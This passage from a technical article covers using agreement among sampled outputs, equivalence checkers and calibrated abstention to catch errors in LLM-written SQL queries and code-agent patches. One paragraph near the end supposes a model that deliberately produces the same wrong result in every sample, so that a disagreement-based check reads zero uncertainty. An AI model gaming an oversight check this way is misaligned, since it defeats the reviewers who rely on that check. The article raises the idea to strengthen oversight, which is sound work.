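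All three prompts contained the same problem statement, so this result does not cover paraphrased requests. Rewording a request could expose a mistake that depends on one phrase. If the airline's question mentioned passengers "including those who have never booked", some of the ten queries would probably start from the passenger list instead. But a model that overlooks those passengers when writing the query may also overlook them when paraphrasing the request. A paraphrase that changes the meaning also creates disagreement where there was no error.

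Voting also reduced failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment, from an average of 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of this drop comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, which the other two can outvote. Without that program, the average for one program would be about 173.

### Confidence in text-to-SQL

For SQL, the usual consistency score is the share of sampled queries that return the same result. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) compares this score with token probabilities and with asking the model how confident it is, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two open models on the Spider and BIRD benchmarks. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

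| Score | AUROC, Spider | AUROC, BIRD | Calibration error, Spider | Calibration error, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of important SQL tokens | 0.65–0.80 | 0.78–0.83 | 14–20 | 10–12 |
| Agreement of query results | 0.63–0.72 | 0.66–0.76 | 17–20 | 21–28 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.55–0.56 | 0.56–0.58 | 25–26 | 52–59 |

Agreement was the best method that doesn't need access to token probabilities, but it separated correct queries from wrong ones only moderately well, and its calibration on BIRD was poor. Shared errors could cause poor calibration, because a wrong query that matches all the other samples gets a confidence of 100%. Coincidental matches on the benchmark's database and the faulty reference queries discussed earlier could also contribute.

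The token-based score ignores details that do not affect a query's meaning, such as optional keywords, and focuses on tables, columns and conditions. Its advantage is less secure than it appears in the table, because multiplying the probabilities worked better on Spider, while averaging them worked better on BIRD. When the probabilities were averaged on Spider, agreement did better than the token-based score for all four models.

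A method that uses information besides the model's own samples might detect a mistake that all the samples share. Hasson and Guo (2025), in *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL*, trained a classifier to find errors in individual parts of a query, using features such as whether a column exists and whether compared values have compatible types. It reached an AUROC of 0.77 on BIRD, while token probabilities were at chance. On databases absent from the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.69. It was also at chance for table names and only slightly better for columns (0.57), so it would often miss a query that reads an existing but wrong table.

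### What a perfect equivalence checker would add

A checker that correctly decided whether any two programs are equivalent would eliminate false merges, false splits and missing verdicts, and would make the largest-cluster bound as tight as the sampled programs allow. It would help most when programs differ on few inputs. For example, if a correct program and one with the circle mistake differ on 419 of a million inputs, testing them on 1,000 random inputs misses the difference 66% of the time, while the checker would always tell them apart.

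A perfect equivalence checker would not find errors that all the samples share. When Valentin and colleagues raised the number of test inputs for GPT-4o from 100 to 10,000, the share of tasks with detected errors rose only from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval. Sampling 50 programs instead of two raised that share from 40% to 81% on MBPP and from 33% to 82% on HumanEval. Wei and colleagues found clusters in which at least five of six programs shared a mistake. They had formed these clusters using the benchmark's hidden tests, so a perfect checker would split them only where those tests had missed a difference.

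Even with a correct equivalence checker, someone would have to specify the allowed inputs and which differences matter. The checker would classify the airline's ten queries as equivalent, so the entropy would still be 0.

If one program were known to be correct, the checker could also decide whether each of the others is correct. But as Gadgil and colleagues point out, anyone with a translation known to be correct would use it.

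## Using disagreement to oversee code agents

A code agent is a language model with tools to read and edit files, run commands and call other services. When asked to fix a bug, it may open a dozen files, change three, run the tests, revise its work and return a patch, the set of edits it made to the project. Sampling several results and comparing them still makes sense for agents, but both steps become harder.

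One run can change the conditions for the next. If an agent executes an SQL `UPDATE`, a second run on the same database starts with different data, so the two runs are not independent samples. Each run needs its own copy of the files and data. Copies don't help with emails or payments, so for those we have to compare the proposed actions before the agent carries any of them out.

Long tasks are also expensive to repeat. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cost of $3.66 for an agent to try to reproduce one suspected bug, so ten runs would cost about $37. The median solution in DeepSWE, one of the paper's benchmarks, is 844 lines long. With three runs instead of ten, a behaviour that appears in one run out of ten goes unseen 73% of the time (0.9³).

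### What equivalence of two patches has to cover

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same two choices as before, the allowed inputs and the results to compare. It adds assumptions about outside services and files, and a limit on how long a run may continue. An input includes the relevant starting state, such as the contents of a database. The results include return values, errors, effects on other systems, changes to data that the caller can still reach, and whether the run finishes. Whoever makes the comparison has to settle all of this beforehand, so that nobody can change the definitions to remove a disagreement after seeing it.

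Suppose two patches change how an airline's website confirms a booking. One saves the booking and then emails the passenger, while the other sends the email first. When everything works, both produce the same saved booking and the same email. When the save fails, both report the same error, but the second patch has already emailed the passenger a confirmation for a booking that doesn't exist. Comparing the patches would reveal this difference only if the tests included a failed save and checked whether an email was sent.

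*Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (2026) measures the share of possible inputs on which a patch changes a program's behaviour. In a benchmark built from fixes for published security flaws, 36% of the program pairs behaved differently on more than 90% of inputs. Users may not notice a change even when this share is high. For example, a fix that rejects every length above 1,000 changes the result for almost all 32-bit numbers, but ordinary requests may never contain a length that large.

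### Patches that pass the tests but behave differently

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. It counts a patch as correct if selected tests from the project pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares 877 passing patches from three agents with the developers' own fixes. Its tool, PatchDiff, prompts a language model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch to remove tests that fail at random.

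PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (30%). The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not classify the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question.

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, that caused it to reject valid points when a certain option was off. The developers corrected the faulty check for imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, so it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. An undecided case concerned saved figures in Matplotlib, a plotting library. After a user reloads a figure, the agent's patch leaves one attribute empty, while the developers' patch keeps it available. The issue doesn't specify either behavior.

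The earlier argument infers an error from a difference in behaviour, which is valid only if the task has exactly one correct output. The researchers could not establish this for two thirds of the inspected patches. When a test separates two patches, the user therefore often has to clarify what the code should do before the difference counts as evidence of a bug. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies of patch correctness and recommends recording behavioural differences separately from judgements that a patch is wrong.

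The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. Running all of a project's tests showed that 68 of the 877 patches (8%) were wrong, but it missed 11 of the 22 wrong patches in the inspected sample.

Kachroo and colleagues found a similar rate of differences with another method. Their system uses separate model calls to predict how each program behaves on the same input, and neither call sees the other program. It flagged 109 of 331 passing patches, and running the code confirmed a difference for 94 (28% of the 331). They also found wrong labels on 216 of 1,200 pairs from EquiBench, the equivalence benchmark discussed earlier, so some of the model answers marked wrong on that benchmark were probably correct.

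Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the benchmark's 500. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited problems and checked for features that the description didn't request in 18.8%. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3.

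One of the flawed tests imports the function `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. Grouping patches by their test results would then wrongly separate two equally good solutions.

### Comparing patches without running them

Running a project's tests requires installing the project and its dependencies, so researchers have also asked models to compare patches from the code alone. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) calls two patches equivalent if every test gives the same pass or fail result for both. This is weaker than equal behaviour, because two patches can return different values that no test checks.

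They collected 170 difficult pairs of patches and let Claude Opus 4.5 read the project's files but not run its code. In one condition, the model reasoned freely. In the other, it had to fill in a template that asked what each patch changes, how each test would run under both patches, and which test separates them if they differ. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Reasoning | Equivalent pairs called different | Different pairs called equivalent |
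|---|---|---|
| Free | 22 of 100 | 15 of 70 |
| Template | 7 of 100 | 12 of 70 |

The template raised accuracy from 78% to 89%, but almost all of the gain came from fewer false splits. False merges, which hide differences from a reviewer, fell only from 15 to 12.

One pair of patches that the template helped with contains a call to `format`, which normally turns a value into text. When it reasoned freely, the model assumed that the call did this and concluded that the patches were equivalent. With the template, the model searched the project and found that the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date and crashes when it gets a number.

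In a second test, Opus 4.5 compared 200 patches with the developers' fixes and correctly predicted for 93% of them whether the tests would pass. The setting was favourable because the model had a correct patch for comparison and may have seen the issues during training.

He et al. removed both advantages by using newer projects and withholding the developers' fix. Half of the patches passed their tests, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 71% accuracy with their method, which requires cited evidence for each step, and 69% with Ugare and Chandra's template. Weaker models accepted almost every patch. On one of the two benchmarks, the published scores imply that GLM-5, an open model, caught only 10 of 64 bad patches on its own. With the evidence requirements, it caught about 28 but wrongly rejected about 11 good patches instead of four.

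### Abstaining with a stated error rate

Abstaining when samples disagree requires a threshold, and the thresholds discussed so far came with no guarantee for new requests. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, provide one for single programs:

1. Collect tasks with reference solutions, and use a fuzzer to generate tests from those solutions.
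2. Generate a program for each task. Count it as correct if the tests indicate that it matches the reference on at least a share 1 − α of inputs.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong programs that it would accept. From that count, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing for the limited number of tasks.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most programs while keeping the bound below a target ε.

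With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted programs is then no higher than the calculated bound. This holds for any uncertainty score, including semantic entropy, although Jeong and colleagues mostly use average token probabilities. A poor score makes the method reject more programs. If no threshold meets the target, the method returns the lowest bound it can find. With δ = 0.1, GPT-4o's results were:

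| Benchmark | Target ε | Wrong, all programs | Wrong, accepted programs | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

On MBPP and Mercury, GPT-4o already met the target, so the method accepted nearly everything. GPT-4o also met the target on HumanEval, but that benchmark has only 164 tasks, which probably made the bound too loose for the method to accept more.

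These experiments set α to 0.35, so a program counts as correct if it gives the right output on at least 65% of inputs. A passenger program that uses `>=` instead of `>` would count as correct unless more than 35% of the lists contained a sixty-year-old. The tolerance made little difference on APPS, where 22.7% of the accepted programs failed at least one test. The method adds five percentage points to the bound to allow for mistakes in step 2, so with these settings it can't guarantee an error rate below 5%.

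A strict guarantee on an agent's error rate would require many labelled tasks. Even with perfect labels, a threshold fixed in advance and no observed errors, we would need 45 accepted calibration tasks to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, and 230 to guarantee at most 1%. Labelling that many is manageable for short functions, but much less so for long agent tasks that each need an expert's review.

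The guarantee also assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Moving the agent to another project or replacing its model breaks that assumption. The guarantee limits how many accepted results are wrong, not how much harm they do, so a wrong number in a report and a deleted table each count as one error.

### Choosing among several patches

A majority vote picks a patch from the largest cluster, but correct patches may fall into several clusters. Suppose six of ten patches fix the bug but handle an unspecified detail in three different ways, with two patches for each. If the other four patches share a mistake, they form the largest cluster and the vote picks one of them. Comparing only the behaviour that the issue specifies would put the six correct patches in one cluster, but it is often unclear what an issue specifies, as the 51 undecided patches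 show.

Another option is to keep sampling until a patch passes a set of tests. Suppose each patch has a 2% chance of being correct and a 6% chance of being wrong but passing anyway. The chance of getting a passing patch is then 8% with one attempt and 98% with up to fifty. In both cases only a quarter of passing patches are correct, so the extra attempts mostly add wrong patches that pass.

According to Wu and colleagues, Long and Rinard found that, for two older repair tools, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Current models write better patches, but wrong patches can still pass when the tests are incomplete. If the agent also writes the tests, they may contain the same misreading of the issue as its patch.

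### Retrying when uncertainty is high

An agent could also use a high uncertainty score as a signal to try again. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tests this with the semantic-entropy classifiers mentioned earlier. If the score for the first program was too high, the researchers sampled new ones until the score fell below a threshold, with a limit of five attempts. They compared this with retrying until the program passed its tests. The table gives the change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points:

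| Model | HumanEval, uncertainty | HumanEval, tests | BigCodeBench, uncertainty | BigCodeBench, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −9.7 | +6.5 | −3.2 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −3.2 | +6.5 | −3.9 | +7.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −3.2 | +25.8 | +5.8 | +20.0 |

Retries based on uncertainty lowered accuracy in five of six cases, but the differences are small. The HumanEval results come from 31 problems, so a drop of 3.2 points means one fewer problem solved. The models are also tiny by current standards.

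The comparison also favours the tests. The paper does not describe a separate set of tests for scoring. If the same tests trigger the retry and score the result, retrying can't lower accuracy, because it replaces only programs that have already failed.

Even so, retries based on uncertainty can do harm if the flagged programs are correct more often than the retries. Suppose 40% of the flagged programs are correct and a retry is correct 35% of the time. Replacing every flagged program lowers accuracy on those tasks from 40% to 35%. Replacing only the ones that fail a reliable test raises it to 40% + 60% × 35% = 61%. In the experiment, the first program was also the model's most probable output, while the retries were random draws, which tend to be worse.

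An uncertainty score is more useful for deciding when to run tests that take a lot of time or compute than for deciding when to discard a program. A counterexample gives the agent more information than the score because it includes an input on which two attempts differ. The agent needs to restore the original files and data before each retry, or the new attempt will start with changes left by the failed one.

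### When the samples agree

An agent's work may need review even when its samples agree, because they can share a mistake, as the airline's ten queries about average bookings did. Runs of an agent also read the same issue and files, so a misleading comment in the code can cause the same error in all of them.

Agreement is also evidence only about the conditions in which the samples ran. All 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged wrong had passed the same benchmark tests as the developers' fixes. If an agent tests its work against a mock payment service that never times out, ten patches can agree on every test even though some would charge a customer twice after a timeout. A proof could cover timeouts only if its assumptions about the payment service allowed them.

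Finally, agreement depends on the model's training. If training rewards consistent answers, a model can earn that reward by repeating one answer more often, whether or not it is right. A model could also deliberately produce the same wrong result in every sample, and the entropy would be 0. Proving the samples equivalent would show only that they all do the same wrong thing. Detecting the problem requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's samples, such as tests that people wrote for the original request or a review of the change.

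Reviewers can also check a random sample of the results on which all runs agree. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among such results is below about 1%. This works for ordinary mistakes, but if a model misbehaves on one task in 10,000, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time. Actions that could do serious harm therefore need separate review, even when all runs agree.

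### A rule for an SQL agent

Suppose an SQL agent writes two queries for each request. A prover and then a bounded check compare them under the database's declared keys and rules. The action should depend on the verdict and on whether the agent wants to read data or change it:

| Verdict | Reading data | Changing data |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of equivalence | Run one query and return the result. Review a random sample of such cases. | Go ahead if the change is small and easy to undo. Otherwise, ask a reviewer. |
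| Counterexample | Show the user the example and ask which result they want. | Change nothing until the user has answered. |
| No verdict | Run both queries. If the results match, return them marked as unproved. If they differ, treat the current data as a counterexample. | Run both on a copy of the database, show a reviewer the changes and wait for approval. |

For example, a user asks the agent to delete all bookings by people who are not in the loyalty scheme. The agent writes two versions:

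```
A: DELETE FROM Booking
   WHERE passenger NOT IN (SELECT passenger FROM Member)

B: DELETE FROM Booking
   WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM Member
                     WHERE Member.passenger = Booking.passenger)
```

The checkers in earlier sections compare queries that return tables, so the agent first has to express each deletion as a query for the rows that remain. For a deletion with condition c, that query is `SELECT * FROM Booking WHERE (c) IS NOT TRUE`. Using `NOT (c)` would be wrong because it would omit rows for which c is "unknown", which `DELETE` keeps. This translation doesn't cover other changes the deletion may cause, such as automatic deletions in related tables.

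If neither table allows a missing passenger name, A and B are equivalent, and a prover that handles these conditions can confirm it. If bookings can lack a name, a bounded check can find a database with one member and one nameless booking, which version A keeps and version B deletes. The system should first run both versions on this database, as SpotIt does with its counterexamples, and check that the business rules allow such data. The agent can then ask the user whether it should delete bookings with no recorded passenger.

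Proving that A and B are equivalent would not reveal that the user meant to delete only bookings for past flights. Gadgil and colleagues describe a weaker check that can help, which proves that one query's results always lie within another's. In their example, a list of eligible voters must lie within the list of people aged at least 18. For deletions, an administrator could require that the deleted rows always lie within the bookings for past flights. Both A and B would fail this check. It can catch a mistake they share because the limit comes from a person rather than from the agent's samples.

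Reads and writes are treated differently because mistakes in them have different costs. Suppose a review costs $5, a wrong number in a report costs $50 and a wrong deletion costs $5,000. If reviewers catch every mistake, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10% for the report and above 0.1% for the deletion. If two equivalent queries are wrong 5% of the time, the agent can answer the question without a review but should not delete the data without one. A backup and a limit on the number of changed rows might reduce the cost of a wrong deletion to $50, in which case a small deletion could also go ahead without review.

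A query that only reads data can still reveal private information, and in some database systems a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data. The agent should therefore use an account with no permission to change anything and access only to the tables the agent needs.

Under this rule, reviewers may see a large share of the writes, because a prover may leave most pairs unsettled, as it did with the model-written rewrites described earlier. Reviewers who mostly see harmless changes may start approving them without reading closely. Declaring constraints that the data already has to satisfy, such as that every booking names a passenger, would let a prover settle more cases without a reviewer.
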